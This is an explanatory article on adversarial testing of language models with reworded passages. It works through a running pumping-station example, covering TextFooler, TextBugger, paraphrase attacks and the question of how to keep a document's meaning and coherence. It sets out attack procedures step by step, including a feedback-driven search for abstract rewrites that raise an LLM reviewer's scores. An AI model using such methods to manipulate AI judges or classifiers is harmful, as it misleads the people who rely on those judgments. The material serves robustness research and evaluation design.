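# Adversarial testing of language models on paragraphs and documents: keeping coherence and meaning

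## How adversarial testing of text works

Adversarial testing of text checks whether a language model's output depends on things that should not matter. A tester takes an input that the model under test (the target model) handles correctly, rewords it while trying to keep the correct answer the same, and runs the model again. If the model now gets it wrong, the altered text is an adversarial example. The method came from computer vision, where a change to an image can be too small for anyone to see and still make a classifier mislabel it. In text, however, a reader can usually spot even a one-word change, and one word is often enough to alter what a sentence means.

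The following invented passage serves as a running example.

> (1) Helen Brandt inspected the bypass valve at the Denby pumping station on Monday. (2) She measured a leak of 12 litres an hour. (3) The station's manual permits leaks of up to 20 litres an hour. (4) However, the bypass valve feeds the emergency pump, and the manual permits no leak on that line. (5) Brandt therefore ordered a new bypass valve. (6) Until it arrives, the night crew must add 12 litres of water to the tank every hour.

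Suppose the target model reads this and must say whether the leak complies with the manual. The correct answer is no, because sentence 4 overrules sentence 3, which on its own would imply yes.

### The formal definition

Write x for the original text, y for its correct output, f for the target model and x′ for the altered text. Then x′ is an adversarial example when three conditions hold:

1. f(x) = y, so the model gets the original right.
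2. The correct output for x′ is still y.
3. f(x′) ≠ y, so the model gets the altered text wrong.

We can check the first and third conditions by running the model. The second needs a separate check, because x′ is a new text that nobody has labelled. For example, if a rewrite of the passage changes "no leak at all" to "only minor leaks" and the model switches its answer to "unclear", the new answer may well be right, in which case the test has found no error. A test is valid if the altered text keeps what it is supposed to keep.

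*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a deliberately absurd example to show why a test must check meaning. Without that check, "he's very friendly" counts as a valid perturbation (the change made to the original) of "he's very adversarial", and a system that translates both sentences perfectly counts as having failed.

Michel and colleagues also adapt condition 3 to tasks whose output is itself a text, such as translation. For these tasks, "different from y" is too strict, since a good translation can take many forms. They instead score the similarity of x′ to x from 0 to 1, then add the relative drop in the quality of the output. A total above 1 means that the attack destroyed more meaning in the output than in the input. For example, if the altered input scores 0.9 and output quality falls from 0.6 to 0.3, a relative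 drop of 0.5, the total is 1.4 and the attack succeeds. If the input similarity is only 0.4, the same drop gives a total of 0.9, which means the attack destroyed more meaning in the input than in the output.

Image researchers usually deal with condition 2 by limiting the size of the change and assuming that the correct label stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states that assumption explicitly and shows that it can fail. One classifier of handwritten digits was mathematically guaranteed to keep the same answer on 87% of test images under any change below a certain size. The researchers changed images by hand within that limit and asked people to label the results. The classifier agreed with these people's labels on 12% of the changed images. People now saw a different digit, but the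 classifier still gave its original answer. This is the opposite of the usual failure, because the correct output changed and the model's output should have changed too.

The same paper proves that building a similarity measure aligned with a task is as hard as solving the task, which matters for text too. A measure is aligned if, for any input, it rates every input with the same correct label as closer than every input with a different one. Anyone with such a measure could do the task perfectly by taking one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. A similarity score can still catch many bad rewrites, but a tester should not expect it to settle condition 2 on its own.

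### A classic search: TextFooler

Finding adversarial examples by hand is slow, so most attacks automate the search. The best-known early automated attack on text is TextFooler. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) used it against classifiers of the time, including BERT, a language model from 2018. TextFooler is now dated, but attacks still use its basic loop of proposing a change, filtering it, and keeping it if it shifts the output.

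The attacker sees only the target model's labels and confidence scores. The search goes like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If a deletion flips the label, add the rise in confidence for the new label. Rank the words by this number and drop stop words such as "the".
2. Take the top word and list up to 50 near-synonyms from a table of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together.
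3. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text, score the new version for similarity, and discard it if the score falls below a threshold.
5. If a surviving candidate flips the label, keep the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and return to step 2 with the next word.

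For "permits" in sentence 3 of the passage, step 2 might produce "allows", "authorises" and "licence", and step 3 would throw out "licence".

The score in step 4 is an embedding similarity. A model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way. "Brandt ordered a new valve" should score high against "Brandt requested a replacement valve" and low against "The night crew went home".

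On film reviews averaging 215 words, the search cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words. On news articles averaging 885 words, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%, and the search replaced nearly 12% of the words, or roughly 100 in an average article. Jin and colleagues had people check altered texts from only two datasets, both of single sentences (averaging 20 and 8 words), so the news articles were not checked. For the dataset with longer sentences, judges gave the original and the altered sentence the same label 92% of the time.

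The definition that the search relies on also has a gap. It requires a changed label and a similarity score above the threshold, so the score replaces condition 2. Jin and colleagues give an example where this fails in an entailment task. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, so a sentence about a kid in a red hat running entails "a kid is running". "Kid" and "girl" are close neighbours, but replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence removes the entailment, so a model that changes its answer is correct.

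A smaller problem is that the pseudocode compares each candidate with the latest edited version, while the accompanying prose describes a comparison with the source. If the pseudocode is followed, each of a hundred small edits can pass the filter even as the text drifts far from the source.

The main figure reported for a search like this is usually its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which it finds an altered text that changes the target model's output. An altered text that passes the search's own filters counts as a success even if it is invalid.

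### From swapped words to rewritten passages

Word-swapping attacks are still in use. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) screened 17 ready-made attacks, including TextFooler, on multiple-choice exam questions to find edits that would lower one language model's score without changing other models' scores. However, current tests often use a language model to make the edits, since it can rewrite a whole question, prompt or abstract at once.

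Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. A language model acting as judge checked that each paraphrase asked for the same information, and a separate classifier then checked entailment in both directions. If each text entails the other, neither contains a claim that the other lacks, so two-way entailment is a common working test of semantic equivalence (sameness of meaning, under some stated definition). Average accuracy across 13 models typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but this concealed larger changes on individual questions, up to 23% of which switched between right and wrong.

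*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a similar check on 285 prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote the prompts under instructions to keep the numbers, the setting, the order of the options and several other listed items, and rewrites that either of two judges rejected were discarded. The four tested models showed no reliable shift on the 262 prompts compared.

Neither of these tests is strictly adversarial, because the researchers accepted or rejected rewrites without regard to how the tested models answered. Their results estimate how often ordinary rewording matters. An adversarial search, by contrast, keeps the rewrites that change the model's output. Rewrites that subtly change the correct answer are especially likely to do this, so a search will tend to collect invalid rewrites that its validity filter missed. A filter that is good enough for ordinary paraphrases may therefore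 not be good enough for a search.

Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, shows that searching with feedback raises scores more than paraphrasing without it. The attack tried to get a higher score from a language model that reviews scientific papers, without changing the science. In each of 32 rounds, an attacking model wrote eight versions of the abstract, and from the second round on it also received the previous versions and their scores. Under the NeurIPS conference's review instructions, the original papers averaged 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 6. An equal number of paraphrases written without feedback raised the average to 2.5. The search raised it to between 2.9 and 4.8, depending on the attacking model and how much of the paper it received.

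Two automatic filters kept only the versions with a BERTScore of at least 0.85 against the original abstract and a perplexity no more than 1.2 times the original's.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) defined the first measure, *BERTScore*, for pairs of sentences. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector that also reflects the surrounding words, then matches each token to the most similar one in the other text. Averaging the similarity of the best matches over the original's tokens gives recall, R, and averaging over the rewrite's tokens gives precision, P. The usual score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). "People like foreign cars" and "consumers prefer imported cars" share only one word, but they should score well because each word in the first has a close match in the second. Because the score is an average over tokens, a single changed word affects it less as the text gets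 longer.

A threshold such as 0.85 is hard to interpret unless we know whether the scores are raw or rescaled. Zhang and colleagues noticed that raw scores cluster in part of the possible range, so they also offer a rescaled version in which randomly paired sentences average about zero. A threshold of 0.85 is much stricter on the rescaled version.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives each token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. "She measured a leak" will have a lower perplexity than "Leak a measured she", so testers use perplexity as a rough measure of fluency. It doesn't measure whether a rewrite agrees with the original. "She measured no leak" is fluent even though it contradicts "She measured a leak".

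### The four constraints

By 2020 there were many attacks on text, and each used its own definition of an acceptable change. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sorted these definitions into four constraints in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, and illustrated a violation of each with the opening line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18.

- Semantics: the altered text must keep the meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this.
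- Grammaticality: the change must not introduce grammatical errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- Overlap: the altered text must stay close to the original character by character. Writing "5umm3r's" for "summer's", with similar damage elsewhere in the line, takes it too far away.
- Non-suspicion: the text must not look as though someone has tampered with it. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader would wonder about it.

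A test need not impose all four constraints. Someone who passes on a pirated document may not care that it looks altered, as long as the content is intact. When a language model rewrites a whole passage, a test may even require low word overlap with the original instead of high overlap. Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, because paraphrases that similar test very little.

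Testers normally use the semantics constraint as a stand-in for condition 2. This usually works, but it can fail. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The meaning can also change while the label stays the same, as when a film review loses a plot detail but remains just as negative. A tester therefore has to know which property the task depends on before choosing what to hold fixed.

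Morris and colleagues examined two published attacks and found that both often broke the constraints they were supposed to meet. Longer texts pose a further difficulty because the constraints were developed from short inputs. Some of the experiments used reviews of a few hundred words, but a single line of verse can illustrate all four constraints, and none of them covers the links between sentences.

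### What holds a passage together

Linguists distinguish cohesion from coherence. Cohesion consists of the visible links between sentences, such as pronouns, repeated terms and connectives. In the passage, "She" in sentence 2 refers to Helen Brandt, and "bypass valve" in sentence 4 links that sentence to the first. A text is coherent if a reader can connect its sentences into a consistent whole. The passage is coherent because the inspection, the rule and the order for a new valve form one story.

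A text can be grammatical without being coherent. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) quotes a well-known example: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." Both sentences are grammatical and the pronoun is clear, but a reader cannot see why the second follows the first and may start inventing explanations, such as a spinach shortage in France. If the second sentence instead said that John had a conference to attend, the connection would be clear.

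The conference supplies a discourse relation, which is how one stretch of text bears on another. Here the relation is reason. In the passage, "however" marks a contrast between the general limit in sentence 3 and the stricter rule in sentence 4, and the correct answer to the compliance question depends on that contrast. "Therefore" in sentence 5 marks a result.

Many discourse relations have no such marker. Jurafsky and Martin report that the Penn Discourse TreeBank, a large collection of texts in which annotators labelled these relations, contains about 18,000 that a connective signals and about 16,000 that readers have to infer. No word in sentence 3 marks the comparison between its 20-litre limit and the 12 litres in sentence 2, so the reader infers it from the order of the sentences and the shared unit.

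## Why edits that suit a sentence break a passage

Two sentences can give the same information and still not be interchangeable in a text. The best-known example comes from the linguist Barbara Partee. *Changing the Context*, by Groenendijk and Stokhof, uses it to introduce dynamic semantics, a family of theories about how meaning builds up from sentence to sentence. One speaker says, "I dropped ten marbles and found all of them, except for one." Another says, "I dropped ten marbles and found only nine of them." If either report is true, so is the other. Both speakers then add, "It is probably under the sofa." After "except for one", the listener takes "it" to be the missing marble. After "only nine of them", the listener hesitates, because the speaker has mentioned ten marbles and nine marbles but not the missing one.

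A sentence-level validity check would probably pass this swap because the two openings entail each other, share most of their words, and are both fluent. The problem appears in the next sentence, which nobody edited.

### What a sentence adds to the context

On the traditional view, to know what a sentence means is to know the conditions under which it is true. In dynamic semantics, the meaning of a sentence is its context change potential, or how it changes the context for whatever comes next. Groenendijk and Stokhof split that context into information about the world, modeled as the set of possibilities still open, and a list of the things under discussion, called discourse referents.

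If all we want to know about the world is which marble is missing, both of Partee's openings leave the same ten possibilities, one for each marble. But they leave different lists of things a pronoun can refer to. After "except for one", the list has an entry for the ten marbles and another for the missing one, even though we don't know which marble that is. After "only nine of them", the list has entries for the ten and for the nine, but none for the missing marble, so "it" can't refer to that marble.

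Two-way entailment therefore tests only one of the two conditions for safely replacing S with S′. It tests whether c[S′] leaves open the same possibilities as c[S], but c[S′] must also supply every entry that later sentences refer back to.

Discourse representation theory, a close relative of dynamic semantics, describes how a listener keeps such a list. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory*, "A farmer chased a donkey" adds two entries, x and y, with the conditions that x is a farmer, y is a donkey and x chased y. "He caught it" adds v and w, which need antecedents, so the listener sets v = x and w = y. But "Pedro doesn't own a donkey" introduces a donkey only inside the negation, so if "It is grey" comes next, "it" has no donkey to refer to.

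In *Do we need dynamic semantics?*, the philosopher Karen Lewis accepts that Partee's openings change the context in different ways, but argues that this difference need not be part of their meaning. Lewis explains it by how people reason about each other's plans. A speaker who adds "except for one" signals that the missing marble may come up again, so a cooperative listener adds it to the list. A speaker who chooses "only nine of them" signals an interest in the nine. Irene Heim, who helped found dynamic semantics, had objected that such an explanation must appeal to the wording of the sentences and would be less systematic. Lewis replies that people reason about wording all the time, and that this reasoning can be systematic too. Other rivals to the dynamic account include the theories discussed in *Trivalence and anaphora*, which keep meaning static but use three truth values instead of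 two.

We don't need to settle this dispute for most testing. Lewis states that the change to the context in the marbles case is the same on both accounts, so a check that compares only truth conditions misses it either way. The dispute matters more in borderline cases. If listeners' expectations decide whether a pronoun works, a tester can't rely on grammar alone to identify safe rewrites. Groenendijk and Stokhof themselves observe that "only nine of them" becomes an acceptable opening if the speaker pauses before "It is probably under the sofa". By then the listener is already thinking about the missing marble.

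Experiments also show that people's judgements don't always follow the theory. In *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked native English speakers which of two short texts was more acceptable. When the next sentence referred to the cow as "it", people reliably preferred "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" to "The farmer didn't own a cow", as the theory predicts. The double negative is equivalent to "The farmer owned a cow" and makes the cow available to later sentences. But people also accepted some continuations that the theory rules out. They found "He also feeds it" more acceptable after "If John owns a donkey, he beats it" than after "John owns a donkey, and he beats it".

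Zhu and colleagues compared these choices with the probabilities that six language models assigned to the same texts. Two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters assigned a higher probability when "It was away on the meadow" followed the plain negative than when it followed the double negative. Starting the continuation with "In fact" shifted most of the models towards the double negative, but all six then assigned a higher probability with the plain negative than with the simple positive sentence. People's preferences stayed the same. The models were small or old, so this is poor evidence about current large models, but it is a reason for caution when using a small model's perplexity to check whether a pronoun has something to refer to.

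### Breaking the links one at a time

The sentences in the passage about the Denby pumping station are linked in several ways. Each edit below changes only one of the six sentences. The question is still whether the leak complies with the manual, and the correct answer for the original passage is no.

Pronouns are the most familiar case. Sentence 5 reads "Brandt therefore ordered a new bypass valve", and sentence 6 begins "Until it arrives". Suppose a rewriter changes sentence 5 to "Brandt therefore arranged for the bypass valve to be replaced". That is a fair paraphrase, but the passage now mentions only the old valve, which is already at the station and can't arrive. As with the marbles, a reader can work out that "it" means the new valve, but no phrase has introduced that valve. The answer to the compliance question is still no, so a test that checks only the answer wouldn't detect the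 problem.

Replacing a repeated term in only one place can do more harm. Suppose a rewriter treats "diverter valve" as a synonym of "bypass valve" and changes sentence 4 to "However, the diverter valve feeds the emergency pump, and the manual permits no leak on that line." A reader may well conclude that the station has two valves. The ban on leaks then applies to the diverter valve, while the bypass valve falls under the general limit of 20 litres an hour. The bypass valve's leak of 12 litres is within that limit, so the correct answer changes from no to yes. If the target model now answers yes, the test will wrongly record an error.

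In *Atlantic Cleaners & Dyers, Inc. v. United States* (1932), the US Supreme Court described a "natural presumption" that identical words in different parts of an act have the same meaning. American courts also usually take a change of wording to suggest a change of meaning. People often read contracts and safety manuals the same way, so substituting a seemingly harmless synonym is risky.

*Brown v. Gardner*, another Supreme Court case, shows how one use of a word can settle the meaning of another. The Court had to decide whether "injury", in a law on compensation for medical treatment, implied that the Department of Veterans Affairs was at fault. The law also covered "aggravation of an injury". In that phrase the injury exists before the treatment, so the word can't imply that the treatment was at fault. The Court relied on the presumption to read "injury" the same way elsewhere. An editor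 who changed the phrase to "worsening of an existing condition" would have kept its meaning but removed evidence of what "injury" means in the other clause.

In summarizing the 1932 case, the U.S. Supreme Court called the presumption "not conclusive" and said it can give way when the subject matter or conditions differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* likewise describes it as a rule of thumb that context can override. Readers more readily take two terms to mean the same thing in a novel or a newspaper article, where writers vary their words for style. So a synonym that would be safe in a film review may be unsafe in a contract.

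One remedy is to give a repeated phrase the same replacement everywhere it appears. Shang, Hou and colleagues (2026) do this to produce extra training data in *Structure-Preserving Document-Level Data Augmentation via Discourse Parsing*. Their method changes a document's topic while keeping the relations between its sentences. For question answering, it makes matching changes in the passage, the question and the answer. Models trained only on the resulting data gave exactly the right answer to 69.8% of English test questions, compared with 70.8% for models trained on the original data.

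The comparison method was back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back. Shang and colleagues back-translated only the passages, leaving the questions and answers unchanged. Models trained on that data got 36.2% right. The two methods differ in other ways too, so inconsistent wording may not explain the whole gap. On one of three summarisation datasets, training on back-translated documents gave better results than training on the originals. Summaries there were sentences taken from the document, so there was no separate question that had to match a passage's wording.

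Connectives depend on how the neighbouring sentences are framed. An edit could change sentence 3 from "The station's manual permits leaks of up to 20 litres an hour" to "The station's manual forbids leaks of more than 20 litres an hour", which is an equivalent rule for most purposes. In the original, "However" marks the turn from a permission to a ban. After the edit, both sentences state prohibitions, so a reader who reaches "However" may expect an exemption but find a stricter prohibition. The reader can still recover the contrast by noticing that 12 is less than 20, but this takes an extra step.

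A rewriter that sees only sentence 4 might also replace "However" with "Moreover", which would look just as good because nothing in that sentence shows what "However" contrasts with. The ban would still settle the compliance question, but it would no longer read as an exception to the general limit.

Tense places events in order. An edit could change sentence 2 from "She measured a leak of 12 litres an hour" to "She had measured a leak of 12 litres an hour". Either version could report the same measurement, and an entailment check might accept both. After sentence 1, however, "had measured" suggests that Brandt took the measurement before Monday's inspection. The leak may have grown or stopped since then, so the passage no longer clearly gives its current size. Linguists have long compared tense with pronouns for this reason. *The Semantics of Anaphora* (Snider, 2024) lists tense, presupposition,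 discourse relations and adverbs such as "then" and "instead" among the things whose interpretation may depend on earlier text.

A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. In sentence 6, the night crew are told to "add 12 litres of water to the tank every hour". If an edit changes this to "keep adding 12 litres", the sentence presupposes that they have already been doing so. That looks harmless in an instruction for an hourly task, but in the passage it implies that the crew were topping up the tank before Brandt ordered the new valve, perhaps even before the inspection. This might change the answer to a question about when the station first knew of the leak.

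Numbers are risky to edit, even when the new value is equivalent. A leak of 12 litres an hour is a leak of 0.2 litres a minute, so "She measured a leak of 0.2 litres a minute" is an exact paraphrase of sentence 2. But the limit in sentence 3 is still in litres an hour, so a reader has to convert units to compare the two. If a model fails on this version, we can't tell whether the new wording or the added arithmetic caused the failure. The edit also hides the connection with sentence 6, where the crew replace the 12 litres that leak out. If a rewriter rounds the leak to "about 10 litres an hour", the crew will be adding more water than the valve loses, for no stated reason.

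Names can cause the same problem as technical terms. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, give an example from film subtitles that a system translated from English to Russian one sentence at a time. The name "Julia" occurred in two consecutive sentences, and the system wrote "Dzhuliya" in one and "Yuliya" in the other. Both are acceptable Russian versions of the name, but together they seem to refer to two different people.

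### How often good sentences fail together

Voita and colleagues also measured how common such failures were. They translated 2,000 pairs of consecutive sentences and asked annotators to judge each translated sentence alone. In 1,789 pairs, both translations were good. The annotators then read the two sentences in each of those pairs together and found that 140 pairs, or 7.8%, didn't work. This is a cautious count, because annotators could reject a pair only if no other interpretation or additional context would make it acceptable.

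Deixis caused the most failures (37%). It covers words such as "you" and "here", whose reference depends on the situation. Most of these errors involved switching between the formal and informal Russian words for "you". Ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader supplies from context, caused another 29%. In one example, "We all did" follows "you saw what happened", and the system translated "did" as "wanted". Inconsistent repetition caused 14%, and pronouns that refer back to earlier text caused only 6%.

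These shares depend heavily on Russian, and someone paraphrasing within English doesn't have to choose between a formal and an informal "you". The system also dates from 2019 and used no context. But the finding that good sentences can fail when put together, and at a measurable rate, still applies when a system writes each sentence without access to the others.

Small failure rates add up quickly over a long passage. Suppose each edited sentence keeps its meaning with probability p, and the edits succeed or fail independently. The probability that all n edits succeed is then pⁿ. With p = 0.95, this is about 0.36 for 20 edits, and a passage with 14 edits is more likely than not to contain a failure. A 95% chance that all 20 edits succeed requires p to be about 0.997, or one failure in roughly 390 edits.

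That calculation covers only the meaning of each sentence by itself. Twenty sentences also form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and the two sentences in any pair might conflict. In a real document, the sentences in most pairs have little to do with each other, so 190 is an upper limit on the number of conflicting pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of sentences, so forty sentences form 780 pairs.

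If we apply Voita and colleagues' rate of 7.8% to just the 19 pairs of neighbouring sentences in a twenty-sentence passage, and again assume that pairs are independent, about 21% of passages would have no conflict between neighbours.

The assumption that edits fail independently is probably wrong. A rewriter that misunderstands the topic may fail on several sentences in one passage, which leaves more of the other passages intact for the same overall failure rate. If each edit has a 5% chance of failing and we don't assume independence, the chance that all twenty succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. The average is still one failure per passage (20 × 0.05 = 1), whether or not the failures cluster.

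The risk falls if the tester edits fewer sentences. The following table assumes a passage of twenty sentences and p = 0.95. The last column gives the number of pairs that include at least one edited sentence.

| Sentences edited | Chance that every edit keeps its own meaning | Pairs that an edit could affect |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 54 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 85 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 145 |
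| 20 | 0.36 | 190 |

### Synonyms that are not synonyms

For the classic word-swapping attacks, 0.95 is far too high. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 news texts altered by an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. WordNet is a dictionary-like database with a separate set of synonyms for each sense of a word, but the attack drew on all the sets, regardless of which sense the text used.

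Chiang and Lee illustrate the problem with the review "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in this sense, and "urge" for another sense, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home. Replacing "recommend" with "urge" produces "I highly urge it", which is not what the reviewer meant.

The attack swapped 26,600 words, about six per text. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the word as the text used it. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense, and about 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. The attack's success rate on this dataset was 57.25%, but so many replacements had the wrong sense that the rate is weak evidence of how the classifier handles real synonyms.

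Other ways of finding replacement words did no better than TextFooler's. Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced and generated 30 candidates for each. The nearest neighbours in the kind of word-vector table that TextFooler uses included an average of 0.22 synonyms that matched the word's sense. The average was 0.08 when BERT filled in a blank in place of the word, and 0.14 when BERT was also given the original word.

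These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. A program chose the sense of each original word, and such programs make mistakes. A word can also fit a particular sentence without being a WordNet synonym, and Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge the candidates outside WordNet's categories. The figures also cover candidates that had not yet gone through the attack's filters.

The filters were also weak. Word-vector similarity separated synonyms from antonyms well, but it was poor at separating right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. Sentence-vector similarity didn't even catch antonyms. When Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in a text, antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the score stayed roughly above 0.80, and many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. When the researchers put an average of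 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, a grammar checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors.

A current language model can read the whole sentence before it chooses a word, so it should avoid most mistakes like "I highly urge it". It can still choose "diverter valve" if it sees only sentence 4.

### When a few edits are enough

Some attacks need very few edits, although the arithmetic so far has been based on the assumption that a longer text needs more. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, attacked commercial services that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews averaged 216 words. Against Amazon's service, the attack succeeded on every review it tried and changed 1.2% of the words, or about three words in an average review. Against IBM's, it succeeded on 97.1% of reviews and changed 8.6% of the words, or about 19.

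TextBugger saves effort by first finding the most important sentences. It sends each sentence to the target model separately, discards those the model labels differently from the whole review, and ranks the rest by the model's confidence. It then finds the most influential words in the top sentences and tries five changes to each word. Four are misspellings, such as "fo0lish" for "foolish", and the fifth replaces the word with a similar one.

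Li and colleagues also tested the attack on texts of up to 200 words and found that length had little effect on its success rate. The running time against IBM's service stopped rising at about 60 words, and they examined the altered texts to find out why. The total length of the sentences that the attack edited rose sharply with text length up to 60 words, then hardly changed. If the attack edits no more text in a 200-word review than in a 60-word one, it leaves most of the longer review's sentences unchanged.

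The number of edited words, by contrast, rose roughly with length for IBM's and Microsoft's services and changed little for Google's. So the attack on IBM's service apparently made more changes within a similar amount of text. Other attacks, such as TextFooler on news articles, aren't sparse.

TextBugger's edits also did little damage to the meaning. Readers gave the altered texts their original label 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.5% for unaltered texts. This is good evidence that sparse editing can produce valid tests, but the task and the type of edit both helped. Reviewers often state their verdict several times, so one damaged sentence rarely changes the label. Most of the edits were misspellings, and a reader who sees "va1ve" still knows which valve it is, whereas a correctly spelled substitute such as "diverter valve" may send the reader to the wrong one.

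TextBugger's method of selecting sentences also suits film reviews better than the pumping-station passage. Many sentences in a review express an opinion on their own. Answering the compliance question requires both the measurement from sentence 2 and the exception from sentence 4, and sentence 3 alone suggests the wrong answer. An attack that scores sentences separately cannot account for how they combine.

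Sparse editing helps most when the correct output depends on evidence that the text repeats, and when nothing else in the text refers to the edited words. Changing "inspected" to "examined" in sentence 1 is probably safe, since no later sentence depends on that verb. If only one sentence in twenty is edited, a person can also check it against each of the other 19.

A low edit count does much less to protect a passage's meaning when the edited words, such as names, defined terms or quantities, identify something that other sentences also mention. A single change to "bypass valve" in sentence 4 reverses the correct answer, although it alters only one word in a passage of about 80. Before accepting such an edit, a tester should find every other sentence that uses the term or relies on it, then either change them all together or leave the term alone.

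## Deciding what a rewritten document must preserve

A tester has to decide what a rewrite must keep before producing any, but Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) state in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* that no consensus definition of semantic similarity exists for documents. They trace the debate to the 1970s.

The instructions that researchers give to model judges (language models that compare texts in place of people) show how far the definitions differ. Suppose a rewriter deletes "on Monday" from sentence 1 of the pumping-station passage and changes nothing else. The result depends on whose instructions we follow:

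- *Propaganda AI* (2025) defines two texts as equivalent if and only if each entails the other. The shorter passage doesn't entail that the inspection took place on a Monday, so the two aren't equivalent.
- Under a prompt in *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025), a text is equivalent to another if its information is a subset of the other's, so the two passages are equivalent.
- A rubric for sentences in *MindCopilot* (2026) gives 9 or 10 points out of 10 for two-way entailment and usually 7 to 9 when only one text entails the other, so the deletion would probably cost a point or two.
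- The judge prompt in *German4All* (2025), which covers German paraphrases at five levels of difficulty, has separate questions about lost and added information. The deletion counts as a loss.

These prompts serve different purposes, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. But a tester who borrows one also adopts its definition, even if it doesn't suit the test.

### Why similarity needs a purpose

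The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that "similar" is ambiguous until the context settles which respects matter. Any two things share some property, so if one shared property were enough, everything would be similar to everything else. If similar things had to share every property, no two things would be similar.

Counting shared properties doesn't help either. Goodman treats a property as a class of things. In a universe of n things, any two are both in exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so every pair shares the same number of properties. The count is 2ⁿ⁻² because each of the other n − 2 things can be in a class or out of it.

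Which properties are important enough to count depends on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's example, a spectator at an airport check-in desk may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers about destination and ownership. Similarly, if one rewrite of the Denby passage drops the day of the inspection and another drops the night crew's instructions, a records clerk and a shift manager could reasonably disagree about which is closer to the original.

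Goodman adds that once we name the property two things share, the word "similar" becomes superfluous. If two reports are similar in that they give the same leak rate, we can just say they give the same leak rate. This is useful advice for a tester, because a person can check a specific claim like that.

Similarity can depend on context and still have an exact definition. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula that compares the features of two things:

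s(x, x′) = θ·f(X ∩ X′) − α·f(X \ X′) − β·f(X′ \ X)

Here X and X′ are the features of x and x′, and f measures how much a set of features matters. The first term rewards shared features, the second penalises features that only x has, and the third penalises features that only x′ has. If x is the original text and x′ the rewrite, α sets the penalty for dropped details and β the penalty for added ones. The formula doesn't specify these values, so someone still has to decide what matters.

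### Six candidate definitions

A tester could require any of the following, where x is again the original text and x′ the rewrite:

- (a) Mutual entailment: x entails x′ and x′ entails x, with each text read as a whole.
- (b) Same facts: F(x) = F(x′), where F(x) is the set of elementary facts that x asserts. An elementary fact is a statement too small to split further.
- (c) Same answers: A(x, q) = A(x′, q) for every question q on a list Q, where A(x, q) is the answer that a careful reader of x would give.
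- (d) Same record: R(x) = R(x′), where R(x) is a fixed form for the subject area, filled in from x.
- (e) Same correct output: y(x) = y(x′), where y(x) is the correct output for x on the target model's task.
- (f) Similarity in a named aspect: Sₖ(x, x′) ≥ t, where Sₖ scores how similar the texts are in aspect k, and t is a threshold.

### Mutual entailment

Mutual entailment suits texts in which any change of content could matter, such as contracts and safety procedures. When we apply it to whole texts, it catches errors that a sentence-by-sentence comparison misses. Compare these two:

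> The emergency pump supplies the main tank. It has a leak.

> The main tank gets its water from the emergency pump. It has a leak.

The opening sentences are paraphrases of each other and the second sentences are identical, so the texts match sentence by sentence. But a reader will probably take "it" to mean the pump in the first text and the tank in the second. Whether a text is true depends partly on what its pronouns refer to, so on that reading neither text entails the other. Partee's marbles example, in which the pronoun loses its referent, would fail for a similar reason.

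Whole-text entailment is also more lenient in one way, because it doesn't matter which sentence contains a piece of information. If a rewriter merges sentences 1 and 2 of the passage, the new sentence isn't equivalent to either of them, but the original and rewritten passages still entail each other.

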